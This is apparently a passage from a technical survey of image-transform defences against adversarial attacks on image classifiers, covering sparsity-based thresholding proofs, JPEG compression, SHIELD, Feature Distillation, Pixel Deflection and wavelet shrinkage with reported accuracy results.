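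Retraining helps least when the task depends on the faintest traces in an image. Ehrlich and colleagues tested two detectors of computer-generated pictures, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. One detector's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 54.25% at quality 10 and recovered to 89.70% after further training. The other, which judges small patches, fell from 93.83% to 53.26% at quality 90, where a compressed picture looks almost identical to the original, and recovered only to 59.41% after further training.

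## What can be proved about keeping few coefficients

Keeping the K largest of an image's N coefficients is easier to analyse than thresholding at a fixed δ, because K limits in advance how many coefficients a perturbation can pass through. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues build their front end on this rule. They take an orthonormal transform and assume that the clean image x has only K non-zero coefficients, so without an attack the rule returns x unchanged. If an attack adds a perturbation e and the same K coefficients are still the largest, the rule returns

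x + Pe, where Pe = Σ ψₖ(ψₖᵀe), summed over the K retained coefficients.

Pe is the part of the perturbation e made of retained basis functions, and thresholding removes the rest. A proof must still show that e does not change the retained set and that Pe does little harm.

### When the retained set stays the same

Let λ be the magnitude of the smallest non-zero coefficient in the clean image, and M the largest ‖ψ‖₁ in the basis. Proposition 1 says that an attack with budget ε cannot change the retained set if

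λ > 2εM.

By Hölder's inequality, the attack changes each coefficient by at most εM. Each retained coefficient therefore still has a magnitude of at least λ − εM, while the others start at zero and reach at most εM. If λ exceeds 2εM, every retained coefficient remains larger in magnitude than all the others.

For the 8 × 8 DCT, M is 8, so λ must exceed 16ε, or 128 at a budget of 8. Much ordinary image content fails this condition. The weak edge from the previous section has no coefficient above 43 besides its mean. Even the strong edge fails, because its smallest coefficient is 87. An edge in that position meets it only if its jump exceeds about 178 grey levels.

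The condition is stricter than necessary. The proof allows for an attacker lowering one coefficient by εM and raising another by εM at the same time, but these changes require different sign patterns, so together they total at most ε‖ψᵢ ± ψⱼ‖₁. Since ψᵢ ± ψⱼ has length √2 and 64 entries, this is at most ε√128, or about 91 when ε = 8. With this tighter limit, a jump of 126 grey levels is enough.

The proposition also applies only to blocks with exactly K non-zero coefficients. If a block has fewer, as in the earlier example of plain sky, some of the K coefficients kept come from the perturbation, however large λ is. Blocks in photographs usually have more than K, because the discarded coefficients are small but not zero. The same proof then requires the K-th largest coefficient to exceed the next one by 2εM. If those two are 31 and 24, the guarantee for the 8 × 8 DCT covers only budgets below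 0.44 grey levels.

In the MNIST experiments of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, the retained set stayed about the same for most images. The overlap between the clean and attacked sets had almost the same distribution whether the defence succeeded or failed. Changes in the retained set therefore probably don't explain most of the failures.

### How much weaker the attack becomes

The two main theorems concern a linear classifier, g(x) = wᵀx, and assume that the set of retained coefficients doesn't change. They also assume that the weights are drawn independently from one distribution with mean and median zero. If μ is the average magnitude of a weight, the best attack on the undefended classifier shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, or about εμN.

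Theorem 1 covers the grey-box attacker, who still uses e = ε · sgn(w). With the front end in place, the score shifts by

ε |Σ (ψₖᵀw)(ψₖᵀsgn(w))|, summed over the K retained coefficients.

Multiplying out one of these products gives terms that each pair the weights of two pixels. The terms for different pixels average zero, and those that pair a pixel with itself add up on average to μ times the squared length of ψₖ, which is one. Each product therefore averages μ, and the whole shift is about εμK. Its relative spread shrinks as 1/√K, so for large K the front end reduces the attack's effect to about K/N of its original size.

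The earlier classifier with 3,072 coin-flip weights fits these assumptions. If the front end keeps 6 coefficients in every 64, the standard deviation of the shift is at most 8% of the average shift. If it keeps only 16 coefficients in total, this limit rises to 35%.

A white-box attacker can do better. Because wᵀPe = eᵀPw, only the part of the weights made of retained basis functions matters, and the best perturbation is ε · sgn(Pw). It shifts the score by

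ε‖Pw‖₁ ≤ ε Σ |ψₖᵀw| · ‖ψₖ‖₁.

Theorem 2 assumes that the weights are bounded and that ‖ψₖ‖₁ grows no faster than log N. The shift is then, with high probability, at most K times a power of log N. The defence thus reduces the attack's effect to K/N of its undefended size, up to a power of log N.

The published proof has a gap. One step is that the distribution of ψₖᵀw approaches a bell curve as the image grows, but the finest Haar wavelets combine only four weights at any image size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent bounded numbers, is enough to fix the proof. If no weight exceeds B in magnitude, the probability that |ψₖᵀw| exceeds s is at most 2exp(−s²/2B²) for any ψₖ of length one.

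The polylogarithmic term can matter considerably at realistic sizes. Suppose the front end keeps the six lowest DCT frequencies in every block of the coin-flip example. The white-box attack then shifts the score by about 0.23, two and a half times as much as the grey-box attack does. The defence weakens the white-box attack by a factor of about four, compared with eleven for the grey-box attack.

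### Trained weights and localised patterns

Real classifiers don't have random weights. Theorem 1 depends on the retained coefficients holding only about K/N of the energy of w. If w consisted entirely of retained basis functions, Pw would equal w and the front end wouldn't weaken the attack.

Training probably pushes the weights in that direction. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues test a linear support vector machine, whose weight vector is a weighted sum of training images. They retrain it on images that have passed through the front end, so its weights can contain only basis functions that the front end retained in at least one training image. Good accuracy in such a test is evidence for the defence, but not for the factor K/N.

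Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use the same projection W for every image, followed by a linear classifier with weights u. This avoids both the random weights and the changing retained set. No attack within the budget ε can change the answer if the score's distance from the decision boundary exceeds ε‖Wᵀu‖₁. This is an exact guarantee for one trained classifier and one image.

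They also compared ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, whose patterns each use only about 5% of the pixels. On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. This supports the preference for localised patterns, although the classifier was a small non-linear network, which the exact guarantee doesn't cover.

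The same preference led Gopalakrishnan and colleagues to expect wavelets to work better than the DCT, which makes sense if the DCT covers the whole image. On a 256 × 256 image, the constant pattern has ‖ψ‖₁ = 256, and Proposition 1 requires a smallest coefficient above 4,096 at a budget of 8. But a blockwise DCT pattern is zero outside its block, so its ‖ψ‖₁ is at most 8 whatever the image size. The blockwise DCT therefore satisfies the localisation assumption of Theorem 2.

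A full wavelet transform doesn't, because its coarsest Haar wavelets span the whole image and also have ‖ψ‖₁ = 256. In photographs, coarse wavelets usually have the largest coefficients, so the rule is especially likely to keep them.

### Results on handwritten digits

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues first trained the support vector machine to distinguish the digits 3 and 7, keeping 2% of the wavelet coefficients, or about 16 for an image of 784 pixels. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 26 grey levels. Without a defence, accuracy was 98.64% on clean images and 0.25% under attack. With the front end, it was 98.37% under the grey-box attack and 95.37% under the white-box attack.

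When the front end kept many more coefficients or the budget was larger, the white-box attack did less damage than the grey-box one. The attacker had computed the retained set from the clean image, and the attack then changed that set. Recomputing the set after each step made the attack stronger again.

An earlier conference paper by Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, reports similar results with a different wavelet and perturbations of up to about 32 grey levels. The attack reduced accuracy from 98.20% to 0%, and the front end restored it to 97.31% in the grey-box test and 94.62% in the white-box test. The paper's wavelet basis isn't exactly orthonormal, so the theorems apply only approximately.

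Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network to classify all ten digits and kept 3.5% of the coefficients. Their theory for networks relies on the local linearity described earlier, so it leaves out the effect of ReLUs that the perturbation switches on or off. They also prove that few ReLUs switch during one sufficiently small step, but this proof doesn't cover a whole attack.

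The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent at a budget of 0.2, about 51 grey levels. The "locally linear" attack directly raises the score of one wrong class relative to the correct one, and picks the class for which this works best.

| Attack | No defence | With front end |
|---|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 42.01 | 85.35 |
| Locally linear, one step | 28.43 | 78.27 |
| Iterated FGSM | 6.34 | 74.97 |
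| Locally linear, iterated | 7.36 | 74.38 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 6.99 | 73.55 |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 5.12 | 61.04 |

The front end reduced clean accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97%. The attackers knew about it and tried up to three ways of computing gradients through it, of which the table shows the most damaging. Under PGD, accuracy was 64.62% when the attackers used BPDA and 61.04% when they repeatedly re-estimated the retained set. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that random starts help PGD because they switch more ReLUs, the effect that the linear theory omits.

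The defence had looked much better under weaker attacks. An earlier workshop paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), reports 84.04% accuracy for a similar ten-class network under a one-step white-box attack, despite a larger perturbation budget of 0.25.

The C&W attack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0.92%. However, it changed at least one pixel by more than 0.2 in 94.18% of its images, so the theorems do not cover those images.

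MNIST is also an unusually easy test. Most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to black or white would remove most perturbations of 0.2 without any transform. Its digits also need fewer coefficients than photographs do.

### Attacks on a few pixels

If an attacker can change only a few pixels, but by any amount, keeping the largest DCT coefficients also keeps part of the corruption, because one extreme pixel affects nearly every coefficient.

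Bafna and colleagues therefore estimate the image and the corruption together. They assume that the image has about k large coefficients and that the attacker has changed at most t of its n pixels. Both estimates start at zero, and each round updates them from the previous round's values:

1. Subtract the estimated corruption from the attacked image, transform the result and keep its k largest coefficients.
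2. Subtract the estimated image from the attacked image and keep the t largest pixel differences as the new corruption.

For example, take a flat block at grey level 100 with one pixel raised to 260, and set k = t = 1. The first round estimates the block's level as 102.5. It estimates the corruption as 260, because the image estimate started at zero. Subtracting that corruption makes the pixel black, so the second round gives a level of 98.4. It also improves the corruption estimate to 157.5. The third round gives a level of 100.04 and the fourth 99.98. Keeping only the largest coefficient would have left the level at 102.5.

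Their theorem applies to transforms whose matrix entries are all at most a constant times 1/√n, and to images that are approximately (k, τ)-sparse. Let a hold the k largest coefficients of the clean image and â their estimates. After enough rounds,

‖â − a‖∞ ≤ C√(t/n) · τ‖x‖₂ and ‖â − a‖₂ ≤ C√(kt/n) · τ‖x‖₂,

where C is a constant. The size of the corruption affects the number of rounds but not these bounds. If the image is exactly k-sparse, τ is zero and the estimates converge to the true coefficients.

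The proof relies on an uncertainty principle. An image with only k non-zero DCT coefficients must spread its energy over many pixels, so any t pixels hold at most a fraction ckt/n of that energy, where c/n is the largest squared entry of the transform matrix. If kt is much smaller than n, such an image cannot resemble a corruption of only t pixels, so the algorithm can separate the two.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019) point out in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* that the published theorem omits the necessary limit on t. Their version, with explicit constants, requires 27ckt < n. The constant c is 2 for a cosine transform that treats the image as one long row and about 4 for the two-dimensional DCT, so on an MNIST image kt can be at most 14 or 7, respectively. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients on MNIST, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one changed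 pixel. In an 8 × 8 block, the condition fails for k = t = 1, although the algorithm converged in the example above.

The algorithm often works well beyond the range of the proof. Bafna and colleagues tested it against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the pixels with the most influence on the answer, and an ℓ0 version of C&W. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Dataset and attack | Clean | Attacked | After recovery |
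|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7 | 41.0 | 86.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5 | 24.8 | 83.1 |
| MNIST, C&W | 99.0 | 0.0 | 72.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, C&W | 87.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |

In the C&W tests, the defender knew how many pixels the attacker had changed in each image. None of these attacks took the recovery step into account, though later attacks did.

Bafna and colleagues also remark that no algorithm can recover the image this well if the attacker may change every pixel slightly. Two different originals can then lead to the same attacked image, which is also the reason for Donoho's limit on worst-case error. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to attacks on a few measurements.

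When the attacker may change only t pixels, two originals that can produce the same attacked image differ in at most 2t pixels. If both are k-sparse, their difference also has at most 2k non-zero coefficients, and the uncertainty principle rules this out when kt is small enough. This guarantee doesn't hold for an ℓ∞ budget. With ε = 8, an attacker can turn flat 8×8 blocks at grey levels 100 and 116 into the same block at 108. Both originals have only one non-zero coefficient, so sparsity doesn't help to choose between them. Whatever the method returns, its ℓ2 error for at least one of them is 64 or more, as large as the perturbation.

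The theorems about keeping K coefficients concern the shift in a classifier's score, so this doesn't contradict them. A classifier can still give the right answer for a block whose brightness is wrong by 8 levels.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove an error bound under ℓ∞ attacks for an algorithm that looks for a sparse image close to the attacked one. Its ℓ2 error is below 6√k times the perturbation's largest coefficient. But with a whole-image transform, that coefficient can be as large as ε√n, the length of the whole perturbation. For k = 40, the bound is then about 38 times that length, which is too large to be useful.

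The attacks in their experiments again ignored the recovery step, and recovery worked better than this bound suggests. On MNIST, iterated FGSM with a budget of 0.15 reduced accuracy to 4.9%, and recovery raised it to 74.7%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 4 grey levels, recovery raised accuracy from 7.4% to 49.4%, still far below the 84.9% on clean images.

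## JPEG compression and wavelet shrinkage as defences

The theorems about keeping few coefficients describe an idealised front end. The defences that researchers tested most between 2016 and 2019 relied on existing methods instead, above all the JPEG format and standard wavelet denoising. Shaham and colleagues break JPEG compression into five steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels.
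2. Reduce the resolution of the colour-difference channels.
3. Split each channel into 8 × 8 blocks and apply the DCT to each block.
4. Divide every coefficient by a step q, which depends on its frequency, and round the result to the nearest integer.
5. Pack the integers into a file without further loss.

To display the image, a program multiplies the integers by q and reverses the other steps. Nearly all the loss comes from the lower colour resolution and the rounding.

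### A quantisation table is a table of deadzones

Rounding c/q zeroes every coefficient c smaller than q/2 in magnitude. JPEG's quantisation table sets a step q, and therefore a deadzone, for each of the 64 frequencies. The steps are small at low frequencies, where people notice errors most, and large at high frequencies. The quality setting scales the whole table up or down.

These are the deadzones for JPEG's standard luminance quantization table. The last two columns show how many of the 64 deadzones are at least as wide as the thresholds used earlier for a perturbation budget of 8.

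| Quality | Narrowest | Widest | At least ±23 | At least ±64 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 | ±1 | ±12 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | ±2.5 | ±30.5 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | ±5 | ±60.5 | 39 | 0 |
| 20 | ±12.5 | ±127.5 | 51 | 38 |
| 10 | ±25 | ±127.5 | 64 | 45 |

JPEG therefore protects coarse image content better than a single threshold. The weak edge from the earlier example has coefficients of about 43, 15, 10 and 9, and a threshold of 23 keeps only the first. At quality 50, JPEG's quantization steps for these four frequencies are 11, 16, 40 and 61. It rounds the first two coefficients to 44 and 16 and the other two to zero, so the squared error is about 180, compared with 412 for the threshold.

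But JPEG preserves an attack at those low frequencies just as well. A perturbation that darkens the left half of a flat block by 8 and brightens the right half by 8 changes the first AC coefficient by 58, and JPEG at quality 50 rounds that change to 55.

The conversion from colour to brightness also weakens some perturbations. Brightness is a weighted average of red, green and blue, so if a perturbation's signs are random and independent in the three colours, they partly cancel. At a budget of 8, this reduces the standard deviation of a brightness coefficient from 8 to about 5.3. An attacker can avoid this cancellation by changing all three colours in the same direction.

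### Ordinary JPEG as a defence

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) ran an early test of JPEG compression as a defence in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*. They reasoned that nearly all photographs used for training are JPEG files, so they occupy a small part of the space of possible images. A perturbation probably moves an image out of that part, and compressing the image again might bring it back.

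One study attacked the ImageNet validation images with FGSM, then compressed the results as JPEGs at quality 75. The classifier, an early network called OverFeat, correctly classified 58% of the original images.

| Budget (ε) | Attacked | Attacked, then compressed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

In one example, the network classified a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, correctly with 99% probability. After a perturbation of a single grey level, it classified the picture as a rock crab with 93% probability. After compression, it again classified the picture as an agama, with 96% probability.

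Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether any change of similar size would restore accuracy. They took the pixel changes that JPEG had made to each image attacked at ε = 1, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image. Accuracy fell to 7%, compared with 23% without a defence. JPEG's benefit must therefore come from the direction of its changes, not from their size alone.

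The paper did not settle why JPEG reversed only small perturbations, but the widths of the deadzones may explain it. If the perturbation's signs were random and the same in all three colour channels, each of its brightness coefficients would have a standard deviation of ε. At ε = 1, even the narrowest deadzone at quality 75 extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of zero. At ε = 10, only 12 of the 64 deadzones extend at least 2.5 standard deviations.

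Guo and colleagues also used quality 75, with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and four attacks: FGSM, iterated FGSM, C&W and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image and moves the image just across the nearest boundary between classes. The study compared JPEG with four other ways of changing the image, including two more elaborate ones:

- Total variation minimisation picks pixels at random and builds the simplest image that roughly agrees with them, where "simple" means small differences between neighbours.
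- Quilting rebuilds the image from a library of a million small patches cut from clean photographs.

Training the network on transformed images greatly improved all of these defences, including JPEG, when the perturbations were computed on a normally trained network. Guo and colleagues then computed new perturbations on the retrained networks, still without accounting for the transformation in the attack. Against these, JPEG was a weak defence, while networks using cropping, total variation minimisation or quilting still classified up to 50% of the attacked images correctly. Much of JPEG's apparent gain from retraining had evidently arisen because the earlier perturbations were computed on a different network from the one being tested.

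*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a later wavelet-based format. Both raised accuracy under FGSM and iterated FGSM attacks, but JPEG2000 raised it more, especially at stronger compression. The paper attributes most of the gain to suppressing high frequencies.

### SHIELD and random quality settings

A fixed quality setting gives an attacker a fixed set of deadzones to work around. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, therefore chose a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 at random for every 8 × 8 block. They also retrained the classifier separately on images compressed at each quality and combined the four networks' predictions by vote.

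Suppose a perturbation adds 8 to the lowest horizontal frequency of a block where the clean coefficient is zero. The quantisation steps at the four JPEG qualities are 28, 14, 9 and 4, so the coefficient becomes 0, 14, 9 or 8. The first setting removes the perturbation, and the second nearly doubles it. The attacker cannot know which quality will be used, but the average result is 7.75, almost the original 8.

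Das and colleagues tested SHIELD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-v2 50. FGSM and its iterated form had a budget of 4. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Defence | No attack | C&W | Iterated FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 75.59 | 10.29 | 7.49 | 18.40 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95 | 74.37 | 52.52 | 44.00 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.23 | 73.92 | 57.86 | 46.66 |
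| JPEG, quality 50 | 72.32 | 71.86 | 61.47 | 50.53 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72 | 67.32 | 62.43 | 55.81 |
| SHIELD | 72.11 | 71.85 | 65.63 | 59.29 |

The C&W column is a weak test of thresholding. At quality 100 every quantisation step is 1, so every deadzone is only ±0.5, yet JPEG recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. A C&W perturbation is barely large enough to change the classification, so a slight disturbance can move the image back across the decision boundary. DeepFool's perturbations were even smaller, and the results were almost the same. The two FGSM columns are a better test, and there coarser rounding clearly helps.

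SHIELD beat JPEG compression at every fixed quality setting on those two attacks, and its accuracy on clean images was close to that of quality 50. However, the ordinary JPEG results come from the network that was attacked, while SHIELD uses four retrained ones. Das and colleagues also tried eight retrained networks, each voting on images compressed at its own fixed quality. That version scored 59.86% under FGSM and 73.54% on clean images, slightly more than SHIELD on both. Retraining and voting therefore seem to explain the improvement, and there is no sign that random qualities helped. The randomness was meant to hinder an attacker who knows about the defence, but these experiments did not include one.

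SHIELD's compression step was fast, processing all 50,000 images in about 150 seconds on a desktop computer. JPEG alone took at most 107 seconds, and total variation denoising took at least 22 times as long. An earlier version of SHIELD combined JPEG qualities 70, 80 and 90, without retraining or random blocks. It came 16th among more than 100 entries in a 2017 competition for defences.

### Feature Distillation and the worst-case step

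JPEG quantizes low frequencies finely to suit human vision, but an attacker can use those frequencies too. *Feature Distillation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) measured the DCT coefficients of FGSM perturbations and found them spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies, so a quantization table that rounds mainly the high frequencies would leave much of the perturbation in place. In the paper's test on a MobileNet, lowering JPEG quality from 100 to 50 reduced clean accuracy by about 8%, and the attack still succeeded 62% of the time.

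Their alternative starts from the worst case. A budget of ε can change a coefficient of the 8 × 8 DCT by at most 8ε, as Hölder's inequality showed earlier. If the quantization step is larger than 16ε, its deadzone extends beyond 8ε on both sides of zero, so rounding the perturbation by itself always gives zero.

JPEG compression has to round the sum of image and perturbation, and rounding can enlarge a change. With ε = 2 and a quantisation step of 34, a clean coefficient of 50 rounds to 34, but if the attack raises it to 60, it rounds to 68, so a change of 10 becomes a change of 34.

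Liu and colleagues avoid this by rounding twice. The camera rounds the image with the same steps before anyone can attack it, which turns the 50 into 34. An attack that adds 10 gives 44, and the second rounding returns it to 34. Because every clean coefficient is already a multiple of the step, the second rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. If all the changes are that small, the defended image is the same with and without the attack, apart from small errors in colour conversion and pixel rounding.

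This is a much stronger result than thresholding alone can give, but it holds only if the attacker changes the image after the camera has rounded it. Someone who uploads their own picture, or sticks a printed pattern on a road sign, changes the image before the first rounding, so the argument does not apply.

The steps must also be very large for ordinary budgets. At ε = 8 they must exceed 128, which gives deadzones of ±64, wide enough to delete the weak edge and the fine texture from the earlier examples. To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues used a step of 20 for the 15 frequencies with the largest typical coefficients and a step of 30 for the other 49. They tuned these values on FGSM with a budget of about 2 grey levels, for which the worst-case rule requires a step of about 33. Their final table therefore falls slightly short of the worst-case guarantee, though few perturbations come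 close to the worst case.

The tests covered six grey-box attacks on a MobileNet: FGSM, iterated FGSM, DeepFool and three versions of C&W. The scores under attack come from 100 images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and the clean accuracy comes from 1,000 images.

| Defence | Average under attack | Clean accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 3.5% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
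| JPEG, quality 90 | 21.3% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Quilting | 50.5% | 63.5% | 32.47 |
| Total variation minimisation | 59.8% | 60.0% | 38.89 |
| Feature Distillation, one rounding | 56% | 68.5% | 0.16 |
| Feature Distillation, two roundings | 91% | 68.5% | 0.16 |

The comparison with JPEG is a little unfair, because quality 90 has deadzones between ±1 and ±12 while Feature Distillation uses ±10 and ±15. Liu and colleagues chose quality 90 because it reduced clean accuracy by no more than 1%. Their own quantization table also stayed within that limit, with much wider deadzones at low frequencies, which supports the redesign.

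The difference between one and two roundings is the more important result. With one rounding, which is all a defender can do with somebody else's image, accuracy under plain FGSM was only 13%. Feature Distillation also did less well against the ℓ0 version of C&W, which changes a few pixels by large amounts that can exceed any limit based on a small ε.

### Pixel Deflection

Wavelet shrinkage follows the same plan as the DCT defences, except that soft thresholding leaves no coefficient rounded to a multiple of a step. Prakash and colleagues criticise JPEG for rounding coefficients of every size, even though important features usually have large ones. Their defence, Pixel Deflection, first disturbs the image and then cleans it:

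1. Pick a pixel at random and replace it with another pixel from a small window around it. Repeat this 100 times.
2. Convert the image to brightness and colour-difference channels and apply a wavelet transform.
3. Shrink the coefficients by soft thresholding, with BayesShrink's separate threshold for each band.
4. Transform back.

The defence mostly replaces pixels in the background. To find the object, it computes a heat map for each of the network's five most likely classes, showing which regions led the network to that class. It then averages the maps, giving more weight to the likelier classes. A map for the top class alone would be unreliable, because that class is probably wrong after an attack.

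Prakash and colleagues tested each part separately on a ResNet-50, using only images that it classified correctly before the attack. The attacker knew the network but not the defence. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Shrinkage only | Pixel replacement only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.9 |
| FGSM | 20.0 | 49.1 | 40.6 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
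| Iterated FGSM | 14.1 | 49.1 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 83.7 |
| DeepFool | 26.3 | 67.8 | 61.1 | 86.3 | 90.3 |
| C&W | 4.8 | 85.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 98.0 |

Replacing pixels produced most of the improvement, and shrinkage added between 1 and 4 points. This is odd, because 100 replacements affect only about 0.1% of a 299 × 299 image. In another test, ten replacements followed by shrinkage gave 75.7% under FGSM. If such a small change restores the right answer, the attacked images were probably very close to the boundary between classes, as with C&W in the SHIELD tests. A perturbation that pushed them further across the boundary might well survive the defence.

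More replacements didn't help either. With 10,000 of them, accuracy under FGSM was 69.1%, and on clean images it fell to 80.3%.

Prakash and colleagues compared wavelet shrinkage with a DCT-based step by measuring the share of successful attacks that the defence reversed. With pixel replacement and the heat map alone, it was 91.1% for DeepFool and 95.2% for C&W. Adding wavelet shrinkage raised these figures to 94.8% and 98.1%, while adding the DCT-based step lowered them to 87.4% and 93.0%. The ranking was the same for FGSM and iterated FGSM. A plausible reason is that wavelets are more localised than the DCT, which makes them better suited to scattered wrong pixels.

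### Super-resolution after shrinkage

Mustafa and colleagues applied wavelet shrinkage and then doubled the image's width and height with EDSR, a network trained to add plausible fine detail to photographs. They intended shrinkage to suppress the perturbation and super-resolution to make the image look like a natural photograph again. They tested the two parts and several rival defences on 5,000 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. All the attacks except the two FGSM attacks had a maximum perturbation of 16.

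| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Shrinkage | Pixel Deflection | EDSR | Shrinkage + EDSR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 31.7 | 62.3 | 57.3 | 71.1 | 92.6 | 94.2 |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 30.5 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 58.9 | 73.3 | 79.7 |
| Iterated FGSM | 11.4 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| C&W | 0.8 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 90.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
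| DI²-FGSM | 1.4 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 67.9 |

Wavelet shrinkage alone barely raised accuracy against FGSM at a budget of 10, from 30.5% to 32.7%. Combined with super-resolution, it added 0.3 to 10.7 percentage points under attack.

Part of super-resolution's benefit as a defence comes from enlarging the image, not from the natural detail that Mustafa and colleagues credit it with restoring. They also tried enlarging images by repeating each pixel, which adds no detail and removes no perturbation. On 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, this raised accuracy from 10.1% to 86.4% under iterated FGSM and from 0.3% to 82.5% under C&W. EDSR, a super-resolution network, reached 89.7% and 90.5%. When they shrank the enlarged images back to their original size, accuracy dropped to 45.9% and 44.4%.

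The main benefit against these two attacks therefore came from giving the classifier a larger image than the attacker had used. EDSR's contribution was clearer against FGSM at a budget of 2, where EDSR gave 87.1% and repeating pixels gave 74.2%.

The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. DI²-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the perturbation, so the perturbation has to work at several sizes. Against this attack, accuracy with EDSR alone dropped to 57.2%, even though the attacker didn't know about the defence. A variant with momentum reduced it to 27.1%.

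### Six defences on the same images

Comparing defences across papers is difficult because the networks, attacks and budgets all differ. In 2018, Shaham and colleagues tested six of them on the same 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. All six transform the image, and none involved retraining the network:

- JPEG ran at quality 23.
- Soft thresholding shrank wavelet coefficients.
- Wavelet approximation kept only the coarse version of the image, with a quarter of the pixels, and enlarged it again.
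- A low-pass filter weakened the high Fourier frequencies.
- PCA treated the rows of an image as data and kept the 36 strongest patterns.
- Patchwise PCA did the same with patches of 13 × 13 pixels and kept 13 patterns.

They computed the perturbations on Inception-v3 with FGSM, iterated FGSM and C&W. For the grey-box test they gave the cleaned images back to Inception-v3, and for the black-box test they gave them to Inception-v4. Clean accuracy was as follows:

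| Defence | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Wavelet approximation | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| JPEG | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Patchwise PCA | 73.0% | 81.1% |

In the grey-box test, JPEG did as well as or better than the other defences for most attacks and perturbation sizes. The exception was strong FGSM, against which soft thresholding and patchwise PCA did better. JPEG also did best in two white-box tests, both based on single-step attacks.

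The black-box results were less clear. Perturbations with a normalised ℓ2 distance below 0.08 barely lowered Inception-v4's accuracy, so a defence had little lost accuracy to recover. Above that distance, JPEG was best against FGSM and iterated FGSM but did poorly against C&W. Soft thresholding helped against iterated FGSM and C&W.

On Inception-v3, JPEG compression protects better against attacks than soft thresholding, but its accuracy on clean images is 2.8 points lower. If its accuracy on attacked images is 10 points higher, JPEG has the higher overall accuracy only when more than about 22% of all images are attacks. Soft thresholding would therefore make fewer mistakes in total where attacks are rare, though JPEG may still be the better choice if a single successful attack is very harmful.

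The gap may also reflect the settings more than the methods. Shaham and colleagues chose JPEG quality 23 because it worked well in the grey-box test, but they used standard Matlab routines to set the wavelet threshold. SHIELD found the same trade-off within JPEG. Reducing quality from 80 to 20 lowered clean accuracy by 6.5 points and raised accuracy under iterated FGSM by 4.6 points. A higher wavelet threshold might have moved the results for soft thresholding in the same direction.

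Prakash and colleagues found that wavelet shrinkage preserved more accuracy on clean images than JPEG, 98.7% against 96.1%. Mustafa and colleagues found the reverse on Inception-v3, with 94.0% for shrinkage and 96.0% for JPEG. JPEG did better than shrinkage against FGSM in both studies, but their results differ on which did better against C&W.

### Trainable JPEG layers and newer models

Since then, research has moved towards treating JPEG as part of the network. In *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, the trainable layer has 128 adjustable steps, 64 for brightness and 64 for colour. Ordinary rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training could not adjust them. The layer therefore replaces rounding with a weighted average of all multiples of the step:

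Q(c) = Σ pᵢ · iq, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−α(c − iq)²).

The nearest multiple has the greatest weight, and a larger α brings the result closer to true rounding. With q = 1 and the paper's α = 5, a coefficient of 0.1 becomes about 0.016 and one of 0.4 becomes about 0.27. Coefficients in the deadzone therefore shrink strongly, but only those that are already zero become exactly zero.

The paper reports better clean accuracy and robustness, though training targets only clean accuracy. But the smooth rounding also gives an attacker usable gradients, because near zero the layer in this example passes on about 13% of any small change.

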